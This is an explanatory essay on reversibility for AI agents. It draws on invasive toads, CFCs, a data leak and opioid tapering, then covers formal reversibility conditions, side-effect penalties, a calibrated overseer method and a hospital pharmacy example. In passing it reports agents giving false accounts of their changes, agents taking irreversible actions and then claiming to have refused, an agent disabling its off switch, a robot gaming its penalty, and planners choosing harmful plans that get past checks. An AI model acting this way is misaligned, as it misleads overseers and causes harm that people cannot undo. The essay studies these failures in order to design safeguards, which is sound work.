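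A much simpler rule, which asks before anything that writes data, would have asked 1,895 times. The five classes therefore did not bring the reduction in interruptions that the researchers had hoped for, but they did catch more attacks. In the 29 runs where the researchers could connect a successful attack with a particular action, their system would have asked before that action every time, and the simpler rule would have asked in 18.

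The system caught all 11 additional cases because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak. An agent can give away data merely by opening an address that contains it. When the researchers counted opening a page as ordinary reading, their system also caught 18. A simpler rule could include the same check.

Saving a copy before each change hardly reduced the number of approval requests. It removed one from the runs without an attack, because few of the recorded actions were private file edits that a copy could restore. A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the requests. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. The paper claims no reduction in real-world harm and calls for live trials that measure it.

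### The rarest capability

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It classifies 435 works by what they allow an agent to do with that information. Retrieving it was the most common, with 269 works, followed by writing it, with 200. Only 66 dealt with forgetting, and 27 offered any form of rollback.

Those 27 include some systems that correct a fact in the agent's memory and others that compensate for a task that has stopped halfway. The fewest deal with effects that have already left the system, such as a payment, and the survey calls this kind of rollback "rarer still". It is also the most important kind, because changing an agent's memory can't reverse a payment.

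Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, and it covers research more thoroughly than commercial products. Interest in rollback is growing. None of the collected works from before 2025 offered it, while 9.5% of those from 2026 did. They also note that recovery can cause new damage, citing the repeated payments in ACRFence.

One reason for the shortage is that an agent's work, unlike a database's, has no single log. An agent may edit a file, add a row to a database and call a web service in the same task. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that travels to every system the agent touches. A coordinating program could then find all of a failed task's changes. It would restore the old version if the system keeps one, and otherwise compensate for the change.

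When several agents are working, the coordinator must also undo one agent's changes without undoing another's. The problems that Zheng and colleagues collected include a report that undoing one agent's work in the programming tool Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

*Tracking State Footprints* leaves open how much to undo at once and when a coordinator should let the agent repair its own mistake instead of rolling back the changes. Self-repair could preserve more useful work, particularly if only the last step of a long task went wrong. But it relies on the agent's account of what it changed and what it can recover, and in the Replit case that account was false. A coordinator that keeps its own record of the changes can at least check the repair against that record.

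## Where do these methods fail in the open world?

A coordinating program can undo an agent's task only in systems that keep records of what changed. Many actions also affect the open world, meaning surroundings that no one can fully record and where other people and processes keep acting. There may be no earlier state to restore, and a harm may appear decades after a trial ends or keep growing after the activity stops.

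### The toads that left the trial area

In the 1930s, beetles were damaging sugar cane in Queensland, Australia. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* describes how an entomologist caught 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935 and brought them to an experimental farm, where they bred in an enclosure. On 19 August, the farm's staff released 2,400 toads at sites around the town of Gordonvale. They had not tested whether the toads would eat the beetles or studied how else the toads might affect the environment, according to the National Museum of Australia's *cane toads introduced*.

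The toads didn't control the beetles and have since spread across more than a million square kilometres, as PestSmart reports. They crossed into Western Australia in 2009, advancing about 55 kilometres a year. The toads are poisonous and kill many native predators that try to eat them, including the northern quoll, a small spotted marsupial.

Toads breed and move, so releasing 2,400 of them near one town didn't confine the risk to that area, as the first stage of a staged release is meant to. A server with a faulty program doesn't normally install it on other servers. Another entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". The federal government stopped further releases for some months, but this had no effect on the toads already in the wild.

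Rollback would mean removing every toad and reversing their effects on other species. Nobody had counted the wildlife of northern Queensland in 1935, and even a perfect count would not have been enough, because recording how many quolls lived in a valley doesn't bring them back. Rollback works for a bank balance because the balance is itself a record, so writing the old number back restores it completely.

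In 2003, biologists moved 64 northern quolls to two islands without toads as a backup population, and the animals multiplied there. The islands also had no dingoes, and after 13 generations the quolls no longer avoided dingoes. When biologists returned some quolls to the mainland, dingoes killed many of them. Unlike a saved file, a backup population adapts to the place where people keep it.

Conservationists might answer that they need native predators to survive and the toads to stay out of new areas, not a return to the exact state of 1935. Both are possible in places. Researchers have trained predators to leave toads alone, which reduced the damage in newly invaded areas, but Business Queensland's *cane toad* describes the technique as difficult to apply on a large scale. A plan to stop the toads' advance across northern Western Australia with modified water troughs received its final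 funding and approval in November 2026, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026).

That month, South Australia also removed a single toad that had hitchhiked into the state, as reported in The Queenslander's *Cane toad’s removal a ‘huge relief’ for southern state* (2026). Removing one toad before it breeds comes close to a true undo. In Queensland that was possible only while the toads were still in their enclosure, or perhaps shortly afterwards.

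### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a replacement. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they passed the obvious safety tests.

CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

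| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1930 | CFCs come into use in refrigerators |
| 1950s | Use becomes widespread, later including spray cans |
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone |
| By 1980 | Some governments phase out CFCs in spray cans |
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals |
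| About 2000 | The chemicals reach their peak in the Antarctic stratosphere |

The warning about CFCs came from chemical theory, 44 years after they were introduced. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate simulations to estimate how early the damage could have been measured if today's satellites had been observing since 1950. The ozone loss would have been distinguishable from natural variation, at 95% confidence, in 1957. Most human-made chlorine at that time came from carbon tetrachloride, a solvent already in wide use by the 1930s.

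Even then, observers would have had to look in the right place, because the arithmetic of staged release applies only to failures that someone is measuring. The early signal was in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone varies little from year to year. Natural variation in the total amount of ozone overhead during the 1950s was at least twice as large as the loss. A longer observation period would therefore not have been enough without measurements at different heights, and nobody had a reason to make those until someone suspected the problem.

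A single year's measurement can mislead in either direction. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to the UN weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), attributes its size to unusual weather. A NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

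Ending emissions does not restore the ozone layer straight away, because the chemicals already in the air remain there for a long time. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, the share remaining *t* years after all emissions stop is roughly

e^(−*t*/100).

That leaves 61% after 50 years and 37% after a century. According to the official 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. In November 2026 NOAA still expected recovery later this century. The full version of the next official assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

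Estimates of when the ozone layer will recover have changed before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the 2022 assessment put recovery 17 years later than the 2006 assessment had. Part of the change came from better estimates of how long the chemicals last, and part from larger leaks than expected.

Some of those leaks come from a treaty exemption that still lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that the use would decline. Reimann (2026) puts the typical loss at 3.6%, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann estimates that if the leaks continue at this rate, they could delay recovery in the middle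 latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts the resulting date of full recovery at about 2073.

Even a return to the 1980 level would not strictly be restoration because, according to Guan and colleagues, people had already been depleting the ozone layer for more than 20 years by then. New ozone also will not cure the skin cancers that the extra radiation caused.

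The ozone case can still fairly count as a success for late correction. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer recovers as the chlorine disappears. The toads, however, kept spreading after the last release. A late stop can work if the effect shrinks once the activity ends, but not if the effect can grow by itself.

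The replacement chemicals also needed monitoring. Many users switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to phase HFCs down, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). At the treaty's meeting in November 2026, governments were still trying to explain why the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere didn't match the emissions that countries had reported, and they failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

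### The Afghan spreadsheet

In February 2022, someone working for Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to contacts outside the government. The sender believed it listed about 150 people, but it contained details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain after the Taliban took power, many because they had worked with British forces.

The ministry noticed the leak only in August 2023, when somebody posted extracts in a Facebook group. It had the post removed and obtained a court order that banned the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. Neither step could make people forget what they had seen or show who else had a copy of the list. In 2024 the government began secretly bringing some of those at risk to Britain, under a scheme it later expected to cost about £850 million.

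The relocation could only compensate for the leak. The court order, which lasted until July 2025, was meant to keep the Taliban from learning that the list existed. But most of the people on it didn't learn of the leak either, so they couldn't decide for themselves whether to move house or go into hiding.

Security engineers can deal with some leaks by making the leaked information useless. If an agent posts a password in a public channel, the password's owner can change it so that people who saw the old one can't use it. The same method works for access keys, but not for facts a person can't replace, such as a medical history or having worked for a foreign army.

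Information can also lose its value because others already have it. A review for the British government concluded in 2025 that the Taliban had plenty of other sources and were unlikely to target someone solely for being on the list. The government then closed the relocation scheme. A survey submitted to a parliamentary inquiry later collected reports of relatives and colleagues who had been killed. It could not establish that the killers had used the list. This complicates compensation, because nobody can say exactly which harm the leak caused.

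### Opioids and the people who depended on them

From the late 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioid painkillers much more freely, and many patients became dependent on them. In 2016 the national public health agency, the CDC, advised caution with high doses. Some insurers, states and clinics turned this advice into fixed limits, and doctors cut the doses of patients who had taken the drugs for years. In 2019 the US drug regulator, the FDA, warned that sudden cuts had led to severe withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

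In a 2021 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Agnoli and colleagues examined the records of about 114,000 patients on stable, high doses of opioids. After a dose reduction, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 among patients whose doses had not been reduced. The rate of mental health crises was 7.6, compared with 3.3. Doctors may have been more likely to reduce doses for patients who were already in difficulty, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference. But faster reductions were associated with more harm, which suggests that the reductions caused some of it.

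Taking patients off the drug did not return them to their condition before the first prescription, because their bodies had adapted to it. Going back to the earlier dose is also dangerous, because a patient who has lost tolerance can die from a dose that was once routine.

The high doses were also harming people, so this doesn't show that they should have continued indefinitely. But the speed of a reversal matters, and the people affected should have a say in it. In its revised 2022 advice, the CDC warns against abrupt cuts and recommends gradual ones, planned with the patient, if the benefits of continuing no longer outweigh the risks. A slow reduction gives the body time to readjust and lets the doctor pause if the patient gets worse.

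People can also come to depend on software. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which it had earlier rolled back for flattering users. Some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o or built their work around it protested. OpenAI still had the model, so it could easily restore it for paying customers, and did so within days.

### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Refusing to act is not always safe, even when every action might do lasting harm. The robotaxis that stopped in traffic are a small example, and there is a larger one in medicine.

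On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. They had found six cases of a rare and dangerous clotting disorder among its nearly seven million recipients. During the pause they found more cases and told doctors how to recognise the disorder, which a standard treatment for clots can make worse. They lifted the pause after ten days. Other vaccines were plentiful in the United States, so most people who wanted a vaccine could still get one.

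South Africa suspended the same vaccine for about two weeks, but it was the only one the country was using, so health workers waiting for a dose had no alternative. The same decision to pause and investigate therefore exposed people to very different risks in the two countries.

In the model used for backup controllers, the command "do nothing" leaves the state unchanged only if nothing else changes it. During a pandemic, the virus keeps spreading when no one acts, and after 1974, every year spent waiting for proof that CFCs damaged the ozone layer meant another year of emissions.

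This also makes it harder to know what a reversal should aim for. As with the shared file, people usually want the state the world would have reached without the action, but in the open world nobody can observe that state. Researchers can estimate it with simulations, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. Guan and colleagues needed 16 simulated histories to separate human effects on ozone from natural variation, and other researchers use simulations to estimate how much ozone the world would have lost without the Montreal Protocol.

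Cautious people can reply that waiting usually keeps more options open than acting does, and that it allows time to learn. This is often true, but it depends on how much waiting costs and whether it will reveal anything. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of a serious flaw that would cause a loss *L*. A pause has a probability *q* of revealing the flaw in time if it exists, and costs *c*. The pause is worth its cost on average if

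*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

With *p* = 5%, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 10, a pause that would reveal the flaw half the time avoids an expected loss of 25, so it is worthwhile. If it would reveal the flaw only one time in ten, it avoids an expected loss of 5, which is half of *c*, so it is not worthwhile. The calculation leaves out who bears each loss, which matters if a pause protects one group but harms another.

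### Ways to limit the loss

Toads and leaked lists are extreme cases. People open shops, change traffic rules and hire staff even though they cannot exactly undo the consequences, and these decisions are rarely disastrous. So one could reasonably argue that actions in the open world differ from database transactions in degree, and that societies have long had ways to limit the damage from mistakes. Most of these, like insurance, work only if someone arranges them beforehand.

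| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with an end date | Few people are exposed, and they know not to rely on the change | Harm that appears after the pilot |
| Quarantine | The thing on trial can't spread during the test | Effects that occur only outside |
| Deposit | Money for repairs is available even if the actor disappears | Damage that money can't repair, or that costs more than the deposit |
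| Insurance | Victims receive compensation | The harm itself, and losses the policy excludes |
| Exit terms in a contract | People who rely on an arrangement have time to adjust | People who rely on it without being parties to the contract |

**Pilots.** Stockholm charged drivers for entering the city centre in a trial from January to July 2006. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during the trial and largely returned when it ended. Voters in the city approved the charge that September, and it became permanent in 2007. Everyone knew when the trial would end, so few people would have sold a car or moved house because of it. That made the trial easy to reverse, but it also meant the trial couldn't show how a permanent charge would affect where people live.

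**Quarantine.** The cactus in Froggatt's warning was the prickly pear, which had overrun a large part of eastern Australia. In 1925 scientists imported a South American moth whose caterpillars eat it. Before releasing the moth, they tested caterpillars in confinement to check that they would not eat crops. The moth destroyed most of the cactus within about eight years. The toads' keepers also had an enclosure and could have tested whether the toads would eat beetles. But quarantine tests cover only the risks people think to check, in the place they have in mind. Officials took the same moth to the Caribbean in 1957, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti. The Australian tests had not been designed to protect American plants, and nobody could recall the moth after its release.

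**Deposits.** Many governments make mining companies set aside money to clean up a site, so that the funding doesn't depend on the company still existing when the work is due. The deposit also gives the company a reason to do the work, provided it is larger than the cost of the clean-up. Otherwise the company saves money by walking away, and a planner that looks for gaps in a rule would find this one quickly. In 1992 the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt and left polluted water behind. The deposit was less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million.

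**Insurance.** An insurer can pay for harm that nobody can reverse, and it may refuse to cover a reckless plan or charge more for it. To set a price, it has to estimate how likely the harm is, which is hardest for new activities and for harm that takes decades to appear. Insurers at Lloyd's of London had sold policies to American companies for many years before it became clear how much illness asbestos had caused. Claims under those old policies contributed to losses of about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992 and ruined some of the investors who backed them. Many liability policies now cover only claims made while the policy is in force. This protects the insurer from claims made decades later, but it leaves that risk with the insured company or, if the company has closed, with the people it harmed.

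**Exit terms.** A hospital that buys a scheduling service can require the supplier to give six months' notice before ending it and to hand over the hospital's data in a format that other software can read. The hospital can then rely on the service more safely, because it would have time to find a replacement and the records to start it with. The notice period has to match the time that switching takes, which tends to grow as staff forget how they worked before. These terms don't protect people outside the contract, such as Helland's greengrocer, who ordered another delivery because a hotel was filling up and has no contract with the guest who cancels.

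## What would a reversibility condition on an AI plan require?

An AI plan needs an end-state condition that people set before the agent starts, much as a hospital's contract with a supplier might require the supplier to give six months' notice before ending it. "Leave everything reversible" is too vague to serve as this condition because it could mean at least four different things.

### Four candidate conditions

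Let *s*₀ be the state before the plan starts and *s*_H the state when its verified horizon ends. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of states reachable from *s* with the available actions, including *s* itself.

| Condition | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Someone can bring the world back to the starting state | *s*₀ ∈ *R*(*s*_H) |
| Open options | Every state reachable from a comparison state *b* is still reachable | *R*(*b*) ⊆ *R*(*s*_H) |
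| Safe handover | The plan ends in a state that trusted people or systems can keep safe | *s*_H ∈ *K* |
| Bounded loss | Some compensation *c* exists whose cost, plus any loss it leaves, is at most *B* | cost(*c*) + remaining loss ≤ *B* |

A reversibility condition has to hold for every outcome that might occur and at any point where someone might stop the plan, as with a machine that has a backup controller.

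Return and open options are the same condition if the comparison state *b* is the starting state *s*₀. Anyone who can get back to *s*₀ can reach everything that was reachable before. Keeping every state reachable from *s*₀ open includes keeping the way back, because *s*₀ is reachable from itself. They differ only if *b* is another state, such as the one the world would have reached without the plan, or if a designer tolerates losing a few options.

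The return condition is very strict if taken literally. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi created a database table and then deleted it, which left a new, empty internal table in the database. This harms nobody, but the database is not exactly in its starting state. Bounded loss would accept the leftover table, since the loss is close to zero.

Safe handover places no value on the starting state and allows a permanent change as long as the people or systems that take over can cope with the result. They fill the backup controller's role, and *K* is again a set of states from which they can keep things safe. Return doesn't guarantee that they can. If a hospital had two days of medicine left when the plan began, going back to the start would bring back the emergency.

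### Learning the way back

Researchers first explored several of these ideas in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A robot that learns this way usually needs a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two control programs together, one to do the task and a reset program to return to the start. Before each action, the reset program estimates its chance of getting back afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset program takes over.

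In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. A simulated robot that pushes a puck learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but eventually performed as well with half the manual resets. But the estimates come from experience, so a reset program that has seen few dead ends may fail to detect one.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested this method and several later ones in simulations with a trap of adjustable size. In one simulation, an area of the floor pulls the robot in with more force than its motors can overcome. With the largest trap, the robots got stuck in nearly every test run. When the researchers weakened the pull so that a robot could drive out, none got stuck, so the failures were caused by the trap's irreversibility and not its size or position.

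Shaik and Venkataraman then trained a safeguard on correctly labeled examples. At a quarter of the maximum trap setting, it reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. At three quarters, it made almost no difference (89% without it, 88% with it). The robot never got stuck with an ideal safeguard that could query the simulator about every state.

Even the ideal safeguard failed in a task where a cube was already sliding towards the edge of a table and the robot arm couldn't reach around to block it. At one of the harder settings, the learned safeguard predicted the falls very reliably, yet 95% of the cubes fell whether the robot used the learned safeguard, the ideal one or neither.

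### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the ban on irreversible actions with a price. The agent receives

task reward − β × *d*,

where *d* measures how far its actions have changed the world from a comparison state, known as the baseline, and β sets how much that matters.

A simple choice is to set *d* to 0 if the agent can still get back to the baseline and to 1 if it can't. But *d* then reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without raising *d*. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a puzzle where a robot has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box to the side leaves it movable but puts the robot on the wrong side of it, so the robot can't restore the exact starting position. Pushing the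 box into a corner makes it immovable. Both moves set *d* to 1, so the robot took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(reach(*b*, *s*) − reach(now, *s*), 0).

Here reach(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't, though a refined version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The corner now carries a larger penalty than the side, and the robot takes the longer route.

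The measure still penalises breaking the first few vases more than breaking later ones. Suppose a room contains many vases, each either whole or broken. Every breakage halves the number of arrangements that remain possible, so the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase, 1/4 for the second and about 1/1,000 for the tenth. The deterrent fades quickly instead of vanishing at once. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this, but someone has to choose the weights.

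Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. For each goal *i*, the agent estimates *Q*ᵢ(*a*), the best score it could still achieve after action *a*. The penalty is

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|,

divided by a scaling factor. If the set contains one goal for each vase ("keep this vase whole"), then before scaling, every breakage costs the same. The goals don't even have to be sensible. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, because an action that closes off many options tends to affect almost any goal.

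The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Gains matter because an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch, which would make it better able to pursue nearly every goal. A penalty that counted only losses would be zero for this action.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tried three.

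When the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes unrelated to its task. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a robot took a dish off a conveyor belt before it could reach a hungry customer, because eating the dish would have been irreversible.

The robot leaves the sushi alone if the baseline is instead the state the world would have reached had the robot never acted. But when the robot was rewarded for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so leaving it intact counted as a deviation from the baseline.

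The third baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has saved the vase, the saved vase is part of the baseline for the next comparison, but this updating can also make the method miss delayed harm. If the robot puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The agent therefore has to predict the later effects of each choice. Turner and colleagues simulated up to the ninth step, which leaves out anything later.

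Turner and colleagues' full method behaved as intended in all five tests, while relative reachability in its original form did so in three. They expect relative reachability would pass all five if it used the same baseline as their method and counted gains as well as losses. Each test used a grid of a few squares, and the planning agents had a perfect model of it.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats when measured against that crash.

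Nayebi includes attainable utility preservation in a ranked list of five goals. It ranks below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. Nayebi chooses the weights so that success at the task can't outweigh a violation of the other goals. Because the agent may not see the whole state, the penalty is based on what it believes about the world before and after an action, so effects it doesn't foresee aren't penalized.

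Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the method for language-model agents, for which nobody can calculate the *Q* values exactly. Several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, score each proposed action and a cautious default such as asking a person. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. Its weight λ changes after every action:

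λ(next) = λ + η × (violation − α),

where "violation" is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations stays within the target if sufficient caution always prevents them. In coding tests, weak overseers held back a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave, and the measured rate was close to the target.

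A long-run average suits small, frequent mistakes better than rare disasters, since a target of 1% allows ten violations in a thousand actions. The method also requires each violation to be reported soon after the action. Harm that appears three months later is counted as zero until then, so λ keeps falling and the agent becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious.

### A fault doesn't search

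The robot that put the vase back found the most rewarding course of action that its penalty allowed, without any fault or intent to harm. Most engineering checks guard against failures that don't depend on the check. Where a brake pipe splits has nothing to do with where the inspector looks, so engineers can estimate how often an inspection will miss a split. But a planner compares many possible plans and keeps the best one that passes the check. If plans whose harm isn't covered by the check give up less reward to pass it, the planner will tend to choose one of them.

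Suppose 5% of possible plans would do serious harm, and a check catches 99% of those. If an agent produces one plan at random, the chance that it is harmful and passes is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. Now suppose the agent generates 10,000 plans and picks the cheapest that passes, and that the harmful ones are cheaper because they skip a costly precaution. It will choose a harmful plan if there is at least one among those that pass, and the probability of that is

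1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%.

This is a worst case, since real plans resemble one another and causing harm isn't always easier than avoiding it. But it explains why a check's record against accidents is weak evidence of how it will perform against a planner.

An irreversible effect can escape a check in three general ways, none of which requires an intention to deceive.

A plan can cause losses that the recorded state doesn't include. If a company's records list job titles but not what people know, a plan that replaces experienced staff with new recruits leaves the records almost unchanged. The plan then seems easy to reverse, because the company can advertise the old jobs again.

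A plan can cause harm after the period over which it was verified. For example, a plan that postpones maintenance looks better on every measure until something breaks. A condition on the plan's end state helps only if the description of that state includes the wear on the parts.

An irreversible effect can also come about through another person's decision. An agent that may not delete an archive can write a memo recommending deletion, and a manager then deletes the archive. A check that counts only the agent's own actions will count the memo but not the deletion. Comparing each action with doing nothing also misses the deletion unless the agent's model predicts how the manager will respond. Without that prediction, the missing archive becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

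### Broader descriptions and human review

Designers could try to close these gaps by recording more, looking further ahead and having a person review the plan. One promising approach is to list the changes a user has authorised and treat any other change as a violation, so that nobody has to foresee every harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used such lists to test 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Someone outside the workspace could see about half of these changes. Many of the tasks were ambiguous, and the agent should have asked what the user meant. But even on the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change, which a test of goal achievement alone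 would have missed.

The lists worked because the researchers had a complete record of three simulated tools. They would not record a customer taking offence at an authorised email. A broader description quickly becomes too large to manage. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a world with only 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs.

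Human reviewers can notice things that designers left out of the description. miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes holding an agent's emails and edits as drafts until someone approves them, and estimates that a person could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. That is 6 to 15 seconds each, which may be enough to spot a wrong recipient but not to check whether a new supplier is reliable. Some actions will also look more reversible than they are. For example, miclchen notes that an employer can technically withdraw a job offer, but with serious consequences.

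Review has to come before the action, and the reviewer can't rely on the agent's own account. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. If a planner learns which plans people approve, the plans its search is most likely to send to reviewers are those whose problems they tend to overlook.

### Moving a hospital pharmacy to a new supplier

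Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to move its pharmacy to a cheaper supplier. The agent proposes this plan:

1. On day 1, copy the pharmacy's records, including patients' names and prescriptions, to the new supplier.
2. On day 2, change the order rules so that all orders go to the new supplier.
3. On day 3, write to patients to tell them that their tablets will look different.
4. On day 5, cancel the contract with the old supplier.
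5. On day 10, destroy the remaining old stock, because the new scanners can't read its labels.

One of the medicines is an epilepsy drug, and the hospital uses 100 packs of it a day. The new supplier fills the store with 3,000 packs and then delivers 100 a day. A check confirms that no medicine will run out within 30 days, and the plan passes.

The new supplier is the cheapest partly because it has no long-term contract with the factory that makes the drug. On day 60 the factory stops selling to it, and the deliveries end. The hospital contacts the old supplier that day, but a new contract takes 45 days, so the first delivery arrives on day 105. The 3,000 packs last only until day 90. For 15 days, patients have no tablets, and some have seizures. The 2,000 packs that the agent destroyed would have lasted until day 110, five days after the first delivery.

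The plan fails **Return** because patients have read the letters, the new supplier has seen the records, and the old packs no longer exist. But any change of supplier that involves writing to patients would also fail. If the state covers only the pharmacy's database, the plan passes, because someone can restore every old entry, including the one for 2,000 packs that the hospital no longer has.

Under **open options**, the result depends on the measure. With the crude penalty, the first letter already incurs the maximum penalty, so destroying the stock adds nothing. Attainable utility preservation would penalise cancelling the contract if one of the extra goals were "be able to buy this drug from someone else within a month". A designer who thought of that goal would already have understood the main risk, although a varied set of goals might cover it by luck.

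**Safe handover** requires more of the hospital's model of the world. On day 30 the store is full and deliveries are normal, so the state looks safe if the model assumes that deliveries will continue. But the staff have only 30 days of stock and need 45 days to find a replacement supplier. If the model allows for a supplier stopping without warning, the state is outside *K*, and the check rejects the plan two months before the shortage.

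The plan meets the **bounded loss** condition if the limit is, say, £100,000, because reopening the old contract would cost £40,000 and replacing the destroyed packs £20,000. This total leaves out the seizures because nobody expected them, and a refund to the hospital would not compensate the patients. A financial limit therefore needs a separate limit on harm to people.

Safe handover does best here, but only because someone included the right disturbance. The hospital can make the plan less dependent on such foresight by changing the order of the steps. Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has done something irreversible that conflicts with a later instruction, no planner, however good, can satisfy that instruction in full. They recommend postponing irreversible steps, much as Gray held back real actions until commit. A better version of the plan might look like this:

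| Step | When it may start | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy order records without patients' names | At once | Data protection officer |
| Save the old order rules, then order a tenth of each medicine from the new supplier | After a successful test delivery | Chief pharmacist |
| Write to the patients whose tablets will change | Before they receive the new tablets | Chief pharmacist and the patients' doctors |
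| Increase the new supplier's share, using up the old stock first | After each observation period | Chief pharmacist |
| Cancel the old contract | Not before day 120, and only once a reserve supplier can deliver within 30 days | Head of purchasing and chief pharmacist |
| Destroy stock that has expired | After a count by hand | Two pharmacists |

The agent should not hold the passwords for cancelling the contract or the authority to have stock destroyed. If it does, the approvals are only instructions that it might misread.

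When the factory stops on day 60, the old contract is still in force, so the hospital can order more under it. Reordering the steps alone would not have been enough, because if the hospital had cancelled on day 31, right after the 30-day check, it would still have had to negotiate a new contract. The longer overlap means the hospital pays for two contracts and may lose a bulk discount. The letters can't wait until the end, because patients need to know about the new tablets before they take them.

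The new plan still has gaps. The reserve supplier may buy from the same factory as the new supplier. The old supplier may close its production line when the hospital reduces its orders, so the irreversible effect could begin weeks before anyone approves the cancellation. A patient confused by the letter may stop taking the tablets, and the stock records would not show it. And if 20 hospitals use the same agent, it may send them all to the same cheap supplier, which can supply any one of them but not all 20.

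### What a ban would forbid

A simple ban on irreversible acts would have prevented the cancellation and the destruction of the stock, but it would also stop the pharmacy from destroying expired medicine, a surgeon from removing an inflamed appendix and a journal from publishing a warning about a drug. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the starting state must remain reachable would forbid this even when someone wants an omelette.

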